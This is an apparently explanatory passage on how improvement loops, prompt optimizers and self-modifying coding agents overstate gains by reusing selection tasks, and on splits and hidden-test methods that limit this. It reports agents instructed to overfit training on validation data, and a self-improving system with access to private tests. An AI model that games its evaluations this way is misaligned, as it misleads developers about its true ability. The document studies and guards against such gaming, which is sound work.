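They also tested two widely used prompt optimizers, programs that automatically search for better instructions. GEPA has a language model reflect on failed training examples and rewrite the instruction, then returns the version that scores best on a validation set. MIPROv2 has a model write a pool of instructions at the start, then searches that pool by scoring instructions on the validation set. In both, the validation set serves as the selection set. The GEPA results below are from runs with a budget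 of 2,250 single-item evaluations. Each optimizer figure is the average of five runs that started from a one-sentence instruction.

| Method and dataset | Reported / held-out gain, 16 items | Reported / held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|
| Loop from a competent start, TREC | 14.8 / −1.5 | 6.0 / 4.6 |
| Loop from a competent start, Banking77 | 11.7 / 0.2 | 3.6 / 2.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 / 18.5 | 17.0 / 19.0 |
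| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 / 3.7 | 4.5 / 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 / 5.8 | 12.1 / 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 / −1.6 | 2.5 / 0.1 |

With 16 validation items, GEPA's validation scores overstated its gain by 26.5 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77. When GEPA started from its own best program, the validation scores showed gains of 25 points on both datasets, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. The optimizer uses these scores to choose a winner, which biases them, so anyone who quotes them as the improvement will report a biased figure. GEPA's published accuracy was measured on separate test sets, so this bias is not evidence that the published results are inflated.

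GEPA's held-out gains did not increase with the size of the validation set. Under a fixed budget, scoring each candidate on fewer items leaves room for more candidates, so GEPA's pool held 91 programs with 16 items but only 9 with 256. The wider search made up for the poorer choice among candidates. MIPROv2 had nearly the same pool of instructions at both sizes, though the larger set took 16 times as much computation to run. On TREC, the larger set doubled MIPROv2's held-out gain.

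Comparing the two optimizers also suggests what adaptive reuse adds. MIPROv2 writes its instructions before it sees any validation scores, whereas GEPA builds later instructions from earlier ones that did well on the validation set. Hu and Tang used their selection model to predict each optimizer's optimism from the size of its pool and the noise in its scores. With 16 items, MIPROv2's optimism was below the prediction on both datasets (5.5 points against 9.0, and 6.6 against 7.7). Wherever GEPA's optimism was large, it was 1.1 to 1.4 times the prediction after 1,000 evaluations and 1.5 to 1.9 times in longer runs with 16 items. Adaptive reuse would produce an excess that grows as the search goes on, but the model simplifies in other ways that could also cause a mismatch.

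### Lock-in

A lucky incumbent also affects later rounds. Suppose its true score is 50% but it scored 57% on the selection set. A candidate with a true score of 54% will score about 54% on the same tasks if it does not share the incumbent's luck, so the loop will usually reject it even though it is 4 points better. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. The incumbent's inflated score acts as an unintended minimum margin for improvement for as long as the loop keeps using the same tasks.

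The margin depends on how much of the incumbent's luck the candidate inherits. A lightly edited copy of the incumbent may pass most of the same tasks for the same accidental reasons. If it inherits all 7 points of luck, it scores 61% and wins easily.

Lock-in blocks harmful changes as well as good ones. After the first round, most proposals in these experiments were harmful, so a hidden margin could help more than it hurts. It would also slow the growth of optimism, since a new incumbent adds to the total only if it is luckier than the old one. This fits the results with 16 items, where changes accepted against an incumbent that the loop had already selected overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 under the model for fresh tasks.

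It is less clear whether lock-in makes the loop reject real improvements. In runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on held-out items, the share that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share that beat it on held-out items fell less, from 50% to 16%, so the late rounds rejected many instructions that scored higher than the incumbent on those items. Nearly all of those gains were smaller than 1.8 points, about one standard error for 600 held-out items, so they may not have been real improvements. The share of candidates with larger held-out gains fell from 32% to 2.3%, almost as steeply as the share that beat the incumbent on the selection set.

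Drawing a new selection set every round would remove lock-in, because the incumbent would no longer keep a score inflated by luck. But it would also give every harmful proposal a new chance to look good by luck, so a loop whose proposals were all harmful would keep recording gains while the system got steadily worse.

Hu and Tang compared fresh and reused tasks in one setting, TREC with 64 items, with three runs of each. The loops with fresh sets accepted 33 changes, 39% of them harmful, while those that reused one set accepted 16, 25% of them harmful. The final held-out gain was 14.4 points with fresh sets and 21.3 with the reused one. With so few runs, the difference in the harmful share could easily be due to chance. The loops with fresh sets also had fewer valid candidates to choose from in each round.

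## Why reused benchmarks often overfit less than theory allows

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same public test sets for years, choosing new models partly by how earlier ones scored. In the worst case, this reuse could inflate scores badly, but several large studies have looked for such inflation and found little.

### New test images for old benchmarks

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each collection by repeating the steps that produced the original. They took images from the same sources, gave human labellers the same instructions, and kept 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

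Every published model tested scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance could explain only about one point of the drop. Either years of tuning had inflated the original scores, or the new images were harder.

To find out which, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. Newer models had benefited from more tuning on the original test images, so if tuning had inflated the scores, their lead over older models should have shrunk on new images. Instead it grew. Straight lines fitted the results closely:

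- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

On CIFAR-10, for example, the best model beat an older method by 12.8 points on the original images (98.4% against 85.6%) and by 22.4 points on the new ones (95.5% against 73.1%). The ranking of the models hardly changed.

Harder images are therefore the more likely cause. Recht and colleagues also built three ImageNet test sets from one pool of correctly labelled photographs. The sets differed only in how readily labellers had recognised the object, yet average accuracy was 14 points lower on the hardest set than on the easiest.

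When measuring an improvement loop's gain, a drop in all scores matters less than a change in the differences between them. If new tasks lower every version's score by 10 points, the reported gain is still correct, but if they lower only the final version's score, the reported gain was too large. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that reuse had inflated all the models' scores by about the same amount. That would not affect comparisons between the models, but a similar error in a loop would count as optimism, because the starting version's score would not be inflated.

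### Public and private scores on Kaggle

The competition site Kaggle offers a cleaner comparison because it usually splits test sets at random into a public and a private part, so neither part should be harder than the other. Entrants submit predictions for the whole test set but see only their public score until the competition ends. The private score determines the final ranking.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average public score was within 2 points of the average private score, and differences in both directions were about equally common. Of the five competitions with larger gaps, one had a non-random split, three had a public or private set of about 200 items or fewer, and one had data from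 only seven people.

The best submissions showed more signs of overfitting. In one competition with 24,532 submissions, the public scores of the top tenth were about a point too high. Statistically significant gaps were also more common than a simple model of random splitting predicts, though even tiny gaps can be significant in large test sets. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set that many people will reuse.

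They did not use changes in rank as evidence of overfitting, because when many entrants have almost the same score, a little noise can move one of them dozens of places. A loop that chooses among nearly equal candidates has the same problem and may keep the wrong one even if every score is accurate to within a point.

Later data look similar. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that public and private scores generally move in parallel, though both can vary considerably. However, Kaggle restricts entrants in ways that many self-modification loops do not. Blum and Hardt note that the site limits how often people can submit and, to some extent, how precisely it reports scores.

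### Why ordinary tuning does little harm

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of tuning on test data. They trained 36,000 image and text classifiers. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of settings, then compared the one that scored best on the test set with the one that scored best on a separate validation set.

Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, and by 0.7 to 1.6 points on two smaller datasets, each with about 4,000 examples to divide between training and testing. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs, both methods picked the same combination, so choosing on the test set did not inflate the accuracy. The ranking of model types stayed the same on three of the five datasets, and one adjacent pair swapped places on each of the other two. However, random search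 does not use earlier scores to choose what to try next, so these experiments provide little evidence about adaptive reuse.

Models also tend to fail on the same items. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were on average both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. Most of the chance variation in their scores was therefore shared, which makes it less likely that a worse model scores highest by luck.

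### Strategies that fit in 32 tokens

Those studies mostly concern human researchers. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, ran a similar test on AI agents that do machine-learning research. They hypothesized that successful strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room for details of the validation set.

An agent called the explorer repeatedly edits a training script, trains a model and receives the model's score on a validation set, for up to several hundred rounds. It cannot see the validation examples. Whenever the score reaches a new high, a second agent reads the explorer's records and describes the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A third agent, the reproducer, receives this description, the training data and some starter code. It cannot access the validation set or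 the explorer's code, and its instructions forbid further tuning.

All three agents were instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The table shows how often the reproducer, working from 32 tokens, came within 5% of the explorer's validation result or beat it.

| Dataset | Task | Validation items | Results reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables | Predict income from census data | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
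| Gene-Expr | Classify synthetic gene data | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| SST-2 | Tell positive from negative sentences | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classify images into 10 classes | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |
| ImageNet-1K | Classify images into 1,000 classes | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
| CIFAR-100 Diffusion | Remove noise from images | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
| HH-RLHF | Predict which answer people prefer | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
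| WikiText-103 | Predict text | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |

The reproducer matched 38 of 41 results, and it did no better with 64 tokens. The descriptions mattered, because on the six datasets where Bertran and colleagues also tried a blank description, the reproducer did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt.

They compressed the description further on WikiText-103, where the explorer had made about 30 non-default choices in designing and training a small language model. They shortened it in steps from 64 tokens to 4 and gave each version to five reproducers. Performance on held-out text stayed good with descriptions as short as 16 tokens but fell sharply at 8, when the description no longer included the batch size and two details of the model's layers.

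Short descriptions limit overfitting because there are fewer possible ones. The same kind of counting applied in the leaderboard example, where the correction had to count every sheet the entrant could have submitted. The reproducer's model depends on the validation set only through the description, and 32 tokens cannot hold the answers to 5,000 questions. For any given description, the model would be the same whatever the validation set contained (apart from unrelated randomness), so its validation score is an unbiased estimate. Serious overfitting would require one of the possible descriptions to suit the validation set by luck, which is less likely when there are fewer of them.

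The guarantee that follows from this count is loose, and it covers the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. The 5% criterion also allows a model with 94% accuracy to lose almost 5 points, so it would miss the small biases in the Kaggle data. The explorer's scores on held-out data are more direct evidence, and they stayed close to its validation scores on all eight datasets.

The argument also assumes that the agents had no prior information about the validation data. A language model may have been trained on public benchmarks, in which case information about them could bypass the description. Such memorization can't explain the results on Gene-Expr, which is synthetic.

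### Agents told to overfit

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the explorer overfit. They gave it the validation examples with their labels and told it that its only objective was to maximize the validation score. On five of the eight datasets, they also used smaller validation sets (200 items for CIFAR-10), and on two of those five they added wrong labels that a model could memorize.

The agents soon began to train on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Reproducers with a 128-token description lost this advantage, and their results followed the held-out scores. Bertran and colleagues flagged a checkpoint whenever the explorer's validation result was more than 5% better than the reproducer's. This rule caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints (100% sensitivity) and cleared 58 of the other 64 (91% specificity).

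Failure to reproduce is therefore a good sign of blatant overfitting. Whether it can also detect optimism of 2 or 3 points is untested, because optimism of up to 10% counted as honest in this experiment. The experiment also changed the agents' instructions and access together, so it does not show whether agents with the same access but ordinary instructions would have overfitted.

### Why small loops inflate their scores

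The large benchmarks show far less inflation than the 13 to 20 points in Hu and Tang's loops with 16 selection items. The simplest explanation is that their test sets are larger.

Candidates in the small loops were not unusually varied. Rewriting an instruction changed whether the model was right on roughly 3 to 20% of items, compared with 15% for pairs of ImageNet models in Mania and colleagues' study. The table shows how far the top score among 80 equally good versions would exceed their true score through individual luck alone. Hu and Tang's loops had 80 candidates, and the calculation is the same as for the loop in which nothing improves.

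| Tasks | 5% disagreement (points) | 15% disagreement (points) | 30% disagreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.6 | 16.6 | 23.5 |
| 60 | 5.0 | 8.6 | 12.1 |
| 200 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| 500 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 50,000 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

These figures are only a rough guide, because real candidates differ in quality and the normal approximation is crude for 16 tasks. Still, they reproduce both the double-digit inflation in the smallest loops and the errors of about a point or less on large benchmarks. Testing more versions changes little, since going from 80 versions to 500 raises the figure for 5,000 tasks and 15% disagreement only from 0.9 to 1.2 points.

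The same comparison shows that a short description limits overfitting only if it is short relative to the number of tasks. Hu and Tang's loops produced written instructions, and identifying one of 80 candidates takes less than 7 bits of information. With 16 tasks, that is enough to inflate the score by more than 10 points.

Overfitting also depends on what feedback the agent sees. Blum and Hardt suggested that leaderboards stay reliable despite reuse because researchers respond mainly to clear improvements on the best score so far, which limits how much they learn from the test set. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) show that this protection weakens when a benchmark reports several scores, because a submission can then be the best in many different ways.

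Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks with a majority vote like the one in the leaderboard example. In one version, the attacker saw an overall score only when it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw the separate task scores of any submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. The second version roughly doubled the gap between reused and held-out scores, from 4.1 to 8.4 points (the average of each benchmark's 90th percentile across trials), and raised the share of trials with a false winner in first place from 49% to 95%. These were deliberate attacks, mostly with 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

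Hiding the labels and fixing the test set can prevent much of what looks like overfitting. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran research agents on 30 Kaggle competitions. When agents scored their own work on splits they chose themselves, they ranked above about 57% of human entrants after 24 hours and did no better after 72. When a separate program scored their work on one fixed set with hidden labels, they ranked above 72% after 24 hours and 76% after 72. Choosing the final solution on that reused set worked almost as well as choosing it on an unseen one. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the decline others had blamed on overfitting came mainly from inconsistent scoring.

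### Conditions for self-modifying systems

Conditions for a self-modifying coding agent are probably closer to those of the small loops than to Kaggle's. Running an agent on a programming task is expensive, so SICA used 50 SWE-bench tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine used 60 to 200, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 500. With test sets of these sizes and 15% disagreement, luck alone could add about 3 to 9 points. Candidates edited from one agent and using the same language model should fail many of the same tasks, which lowers the disagreement rate, but their results also vary between attempts, which raises it.

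Such systems also tend to have access to more information than a Kaggle entrant does. The Darwin Gödel Machine's access to private tests is closer to the access Bertran and colleagues gave the agents they told to overfit, though the Darwin Gödel Machine was not told to do so.

But many of its edits were simple. A tool that displays a range of lines takes one sentence to describe and would probably help on new tasks too. A long list of hints about particular software projects would be harder to compress and more likely to fit only the selection set. Systems like Bertran and colleagues' explorer, which train models and score them on thousands of hidden examples, have a much lower risk of overfitting from reuse.

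## Dividing the tasks into search, selection and final sets

An improvement loop needs tasks for three purposes: to give the proposer failures to learn from, to provide scores for choosing between versions, and to let the developers measure at the end how much the system has improved. If the same tasks serve more than one purpose, either the choice between versions or the final measurement becomes less reliable.

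### What each set is for

The proposer may study everything about the *search tasks*, including logs of failed attempts and even private tests, because nobody treats scores on these tasks as evidence. The proposer should see as little as possible of the *selection set*. The *final set* consists of held-out tasks.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, used all three sets to improve a coding agent's scaffold (also called a harness). They took 110 search tasks, 50 selection tasks and 108 final tasks from SWE-rebench, a collection of GitHub issues that grows every month. In each of six rounds, a model read the agent's logs on the search tasks and wrote up to three new scaffolds. The program compared these on up to 12 search tasks and ran the best one on the selection set. After the last round, it reran the two versions with the best selection scores, kept the better one, froze it and tested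 it on the final set.

### When two sets overlap

If the loop uses the same tasks for search and selection, it may keep fixes that suit only those tasks. The final score is still unbiased, but the chosen system may be worse. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts this risk by splitting each benchmark at random into just two halves. It uses one half to propose changes, select among them and decide when to stop, and the other only to measure performance.

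Overlap between the selection and final sets is worse, because it makes the reported result wrong. This overlap often happens when developers choose a checkpoint, a copy of a model saved partway through training. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured the effect on 75 training runs in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They split the test items in half, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used to choose it and 0.05 points better on the other.

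The bias can be much larger. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, inspected the code of nine systems that detect intruders from records of computer activity. Four of them used the correct test answers to choose a checkpoint, an alarm threshold or a set of models. In an experiment with 160 trained models, using the last checkpoint instead of the one with the best test score lowered a precision score that runs from 0 to 1 by 0.16 to 0.33, although the ranking of the detectors stayed the same.

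Some of the improvement from such a choice can be real, but separate data are needed to tell how much. Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, trained models to recognise emotions from brain recordings, then increased the number of candidate checkpoints from 5 to 80. When all recordings came from the same session, one type of model gained 6.2 points on the trials used for choosing and nothing on other trials. When the training and test recordings came from different sessions, it gained 8 to 9 points on the trials used for choosing and 3 to 4.5 on other trials from the same session.

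Researchers have commonly used the same tasks for selection and final testing. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) found that most papers in one branch of image recognition had no validation set and reported the best test score seen during training. Chen and colleagues reviewed 90 studies of systems described as recursively self-improving and found that 60% tested the resulting system on tasks not used for selection.

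### Confirming a choice on fresh tasks

In a select-then-confirm design, developers choose a version on one set of tasks and score only the winner on another. The luck that helped it win does not carry over to the second set, so its score there is unbiased.

Wang, Ge and colleagues tested eight variants of their method, and the best solved 42.3% of the final tasks, compared with 34.0% for the starting agent. They used the selection set to choose each variant's scaffold, but picking the best of eight variants by final score is also a selection, so the gain of 8.3 points may be slightly too high. They also tested every variant on 107 newer tasks, most in other programming languages. The same variant scored 37.7% there and the starting agent 27.4%, which suggests most of the gain was real.

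Rerunning the winner on the same tasks is a weaker check because it removes only luck from inconsistent attempts. That luck still matters a good deal. In these experiments, half of the changes that new scaffolds made to selection task results disappeared on a second attempt.

A confirmation set works only once, because developers who see a poor result, return to the search and test the next winner on the same tasks are using it as a second selection set. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) describes a strict form of single use, in which the researchers developed their whole method on 2,121 of 4,242 people and planned to run it once on the other half, after peer review.

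Developers can also draw fresh selection tasks for every round. This prevents adaptive reuse and lock-in but quickly uses up the supply of tasks. Spreading 500 tasks over 20 rounds leaves 25 per round. If two versions get different results on a fifth of tasks, the standard error of the difference in their scores is 8.9 percentage points on 25 tasks, compared with 2.0 on all 500. This approach therefore suits benchmarks whose tasks are easy to generate.

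### Nested cross-validation

Where data are too scarce for a separate test set, *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) suggests nested cross-validation. In ordinary cross-validation, the data are in several parts, called folds, and each fold takes a turn as the test set. The nested version has two levels, an inner one that chooses and an outer one that measures. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) sets out the steps for ordinary models. For an improvement loop, they become:

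1. Divide the tasks into, say, five outer folds.
2. Set one fold aside. Run the whole loop on the other four, using some of their tasks for search and the rest for selection.
3. Freeze the version that the loop selects. Score it and the starting version on the fold set aside.
4. Start again from the original system, with no notes or code from the previous run, and set aside a different fold.
5. After all five folds have had a turn, average the five gains.
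6. To get a system for use, run the loop once more on all the tasks.

The inner level often uses cross-validation too. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a formula for the number of training runs. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 possible settings, the total is 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505. A self-modifying agent can use one selection set in each outer fold instead, but it still needs a full search every time. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's price of about $22,000 per search, the six searches would cost about $132,000.

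The average gain describes the search procedure, not any one system. The five searches produce five different agents. The sixth search produces another agent but uses every task, so none remain to test it. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains this by treating choosing the settings and training as a single new algorithm. Cross-validation can measure that algorithm only if it repeats the choice of settings inside each fold.

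The average gain across searches is the right quantity for a researcher asking whether a loop tends to produce improvements, but it is less useful to someone about to deploy the sixth agent. If four searches gained 10 points and one lost 15, the average gain would be 5 points, yet the sixth agent could have improved or gotten worse. Developers who need evidence about a particular agent have to test that agent on tasks its search did not use.

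The results of nested cross-validation also look more precise than they are if developers treat the folds as independent, because any two searches share most of their tasks. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) checked the usual 95% confidence interval for ordinary cross-validation on 2,047 datasets. The interval contained the right value only 55% of the time.

*Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) argues against the nested procedure on the grounds that a bias shared by all the methods does not affect which of them ranks first. This argument may hold when comparing two loops that test similar numbers of similar candidates, but it fails when one loop tests far more than the other. It also does not apply to a reported gain, which compares a selected version with an unselected one.

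### Keeping related tasks together

A random split can put closely related tasks in both the search and final sets. Two issues from the same repository may require the same test command or the same helper function. If an agent writes these details into its prompt during the search, it will do better on final tasks from that repository but not on tasks from a new one. *EngramBench* (2026) criticises benchmarks that let agents learn from past issues in a project such as Django and then test them on further issues in the same project, where copying old code can be mistaken for a transferable skill.

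*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) documents a case of such leakage. Its models predicted how soon programmers would remove lines of code. They were scored on concordance, the share of pairs a model puts in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the result for each way of splitting the data.

| How the lines were split | Concordance |
|---|---|
| By file | 0.83 |
| By the commit that added them | about 0.75 |
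| By date, testing on a later period | 0.72 |

A commit is a saved set of changes that can add lines to many files at once. Splitting by file can therefore put lines from the same commit on both sides of the split, and a model can learn what happened to some of them and predict the same for the rest. Programmers also delete many lines at once. The 100 largest deletions accounted for 44% of the lines that were added in one half-year and deleted within a year.

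The leak can be just as large outside software. *Refnd* (2026) reports that a model's predictions about peptides (short chains of amino acids) correlated at 0.66 with the true values under a random split. The correlation fell to about 0.51 when similar sequences were kept in the same set.

The remedy is to assign each group of related tasks to a single set. A group might be all the programming tasks from one repository, or all the variants of one mathematics question. Chang and colleagues grouped their validation items by source question, and 305 of them came from only 244 questions.

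How tasks should be grouped depends on what will be new when people use the system. Baygin and colleagues note that 600 brain recordings from 30 people amount to 30 independent cases if the model has to work on new people. By the same reasoning, the Darwin Gödel Machine's 200 SWE-bench tasks amount to three cases if the claim is about new software projects, because they come from three projects. A company that wants an agent for its own repository could reasonably test on later issues from that repository. A split by repository would instead measure how well the agent works on unfamiliar repositories, and would probably give a lower score.

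Grouping related tasks does not remove every connection between the sets. *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education* (2026) notes that separate student assignments can share starter code, libraries and examples. Separate repositories can also share these materials.

### Splitting by date

A split by date puts older tasks in the search and selection sets and newer ones in the final set. It suits systems that will face future tasks, especially if the tasks change over time. It also prevents leakage between versions of a repository, since a later version may contain the solution to an earlier issue. If the final tasks are newer than the language model's training data, the split also prevents leakage from that data.

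Roth found that ignoring dates raised a model's AUC by 0.023 on average across 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, but the effect was close to zero on datasets without real change over time. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

Splitting tasks by date does not replace splitting them by group. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), one model that sorts purchases into categories was tested on a split by date. It was right on 53% of the items whose exact text had appeared in training and on 27% of the others. The combined score is realistic if the same purchases recur in practice, but it is a poor measure of accuracy on unfamiliar purchases. A single cutoff date can also mislead, since concordance in the study of code removal ranged from 0.55 to 0.72 across five cutoffs.

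Developers can separate the tasks by both date and repository. The main final set in *VERSE* came from a later month than the search and selection tasks and shared no repository with them.

### Terminal-Bench with disjoint tasks

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divided the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for search, 10 for selection and 34 for the final test. The starting scaffold had a single command-line tool. A model read reports on the agent's attempts at the search tasks and rewrote the scaffold's prompts, tools and memory, producing five versions, including the original. The version with the best selection score then attempted the final tasks. The table shows final scores averaged over two runs.

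| Model | Starting scaffold (%) | Selected scaffold (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| Average | 63.2 | 63.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 did no better with ten versions than with five, and ended at 63.0%. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method generalises poorly and is prone to severe overfitting.

The final set is too small to support such a firm conclusion. The standard error of one comparison is √(0.20/34), or 7.7 percentage points, if a fifth of the tasks change result between two versions, and 5.4 points if a tenth do. Two runs on 34 tasks make 68 attempts, so one attempt changes a score by about 1.5 points, which is roughly the size of each difference in the table.

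Averaging makes the evidence somewhat stronger. With a fifth of the tasks changing, two runs would reduce the standard error for one model to 5.4 points at best, if all the changes came from inconsistent attempts. Averaging three models with independent errors would reduce it to between 3.1 and 4.4 points, but the true figure is probably higher because the models attempted the same tasks. An average gain of 10 points is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of 5.

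Even when Wang, Zhu and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, the average score for a single attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. The larger gains they report on those tasks come from counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, and making repeated attempts with the original scaffold did even better. A gain of 2 points on the search tasks and none on the final tasks is consistent with mild overfitting, chance, or a method that does very little.

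A larger experiment supports the last explanation. Wang, Ge and colleagues ran four published methods three times each, with different models. They used 104 tasks from an older version of Terminal-Bench for the search and all 89 tasks from a newer version as the final set. Each method's average final score was within a point of the starting agent's 37.1%. Scores on Terminal-Bench may not depend much on the scaffold, since a shell tool and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve. One of these methods gained 5.2 points on the final set of SWE-rebench, though in a single search with another pair of models.

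### The cost of reserving tasks

The proposer cannot learn from tasks reserved for the final measurement, and the loop cannot use them to choose among scaffolds. With only 89 tasks, any split leaves at least one set too small. The split used here had 45 tasks for search, 10 for selection and 34 for the final test. If a fifth of tasks change result between two scaffolds, a comparison has a standard error of 14 points on the selection set and 7.7 points on the final set, so the choice among five scaffolds was close to random. Moving 10 tasks from the final set to the selection set would reduce the selection error to 10 points but raise the final error to 9.1.

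*HarnessBank* (2026) put most of its SWE-bench tasks into the search, using 101 to develop a scaffold and 26 to test it. The gain was 13.9 points on the development tasks and 5.1 on the test tasks, where the standard error was about 6.5. The paper attributes the weak test result to noise rather than overfitting, but 26 tasks are too few to distinguish between the two.

The more the candidates differ, the more tasks are worth putting in the selection set. When Chang and colleagues increased theirs from 32 items to more than 300, accuracy on separate test items rose by only 0.32 points. Even then, the chosen checkpoint was no better on average than the last one, so keeping the last checkpoint would have worked as well without using those items. Scaffold edits vary more. In 15 of 18 runs by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the version chosen on the selection set equalled or beat the last version on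 the final set, by up to 6.8 points. In the other three runs, it was at most 1.6 points worse.

Nested cross-validation avoids part of the sacrifice because it uses every task for measurement in turn. If all 89 tasks contributed, the standard error would fall from 7.7 points to about 4.7, though overlap between the searches would make it somewhat higher. Developers would have to run several complete searches instead of one.

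## Limiting what the system learns from a hidden test

Developers who cannot supply fresh tasks for every round can still reduce the harm from reusing tasks by limiting what the loop learns from each test. They keep the selection tasks hidden, and a separate program scores each candidate and returns only a short answer. A hidden set can support many such queries if each answer reveals little.

### Counting the possible answers

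Suppose a loop learns about the hidden tasks only through feedback that can take M different forms. If everything else is held constant, including the search tasks and the random seeds, the feedback determines the final system, so the loop can produce at most M different systems. In principle, developers could run the loop once with each possible form of feedback and list all of these systems before drawing the hidden tasks.

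For any one system on that list, the hidden tasks are a fresh sample, so the formula used earlier for sheets of random answers applies, with M in place of the number of sheets. It rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which puts the chance that one system's score on n tasks lies more than ε from its true score at no more than 2e^(−2ε²n). The chance that this happens to at least one of the M systems is no more than the sum of their separate chances (a union bound). Setting that sum equal to δ, the risk that the developers will accept, gives

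ε = √(ln(2M/δ)/(2n))

With probability at least 1 − δ, every score on the list is within ε of its true value, including the score of whichever system the loop selects. This holds even if the proposer tries to exploit the feedback.

Over 20 rounds, accept-or-reject answers can form 2^20 different sequences, or about a million. Exact scores on 500 tasks can form 501^20 sequences. The table shows ε for a 5% risk.

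| Feedback over 20 rounds | 500 tasks (points) | 5,000 tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| Accept or reject | 13.2 | 4.2 |
| Exact score | 35.8 | 13.2 |

These are worst-case limits, and ordinary loops should do much better. The same counting also works for guarantees that aren't about averages. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* explains that if a check would mislead with probability β on fresh data, that probability is at most 2^k × β after k bits of feedback.

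The formula limits how much a single score can be inflated, but a reported gain depends on two scores. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, point out that the gains from successive rounds add up to the difference between the last score and the first. The total can therefore overstate the true gain by at most 2ε, however many rounds there are.

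M must include every route by which the hidden tasks can influence the system. If a developer looks at a hidden score and restarts the search, that decision counts as feedback too. As with short prompts, the argument fails if the language model's training data included the hidden tasks.

### Thresholdout

Thresholdout, a method from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, gives an analyst full access to a training set but only filtered answers about a hidden test set. In an improvement loop, the search tasks could serve as the training set.

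The developers first choose a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B. For each model that the analyst submits, the program then follows these steps:

1. If the budget has run out, give no answer.
2. Calculate the gap between the model's average scores on the training set and the hidden set.
3. Compare the gap with T plus some random noise.
4. If the gap is smaller, return the training score.
5. If the gap is larger, return the hidden score plus fresh noise, and reduce the budget by one.

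Suppose T is 4 points and the noise is negligible. If a model scores 62% on the training set and 60% on the hidden set, the analyst receives the answer 62% and learns only that the two scores are close. If a model scores 70% and 61%, the analyst receives an answer of about 61%, which uses one unit of the budget.

The noise keeps any single hidden item from having much effect on the answers. This property is called differential privacy, and it comes from research on protecting people's records in published statistics. It still holds, in a weaker form, when later queries depend on earlier answers, so it also protects against adaptive reuse.

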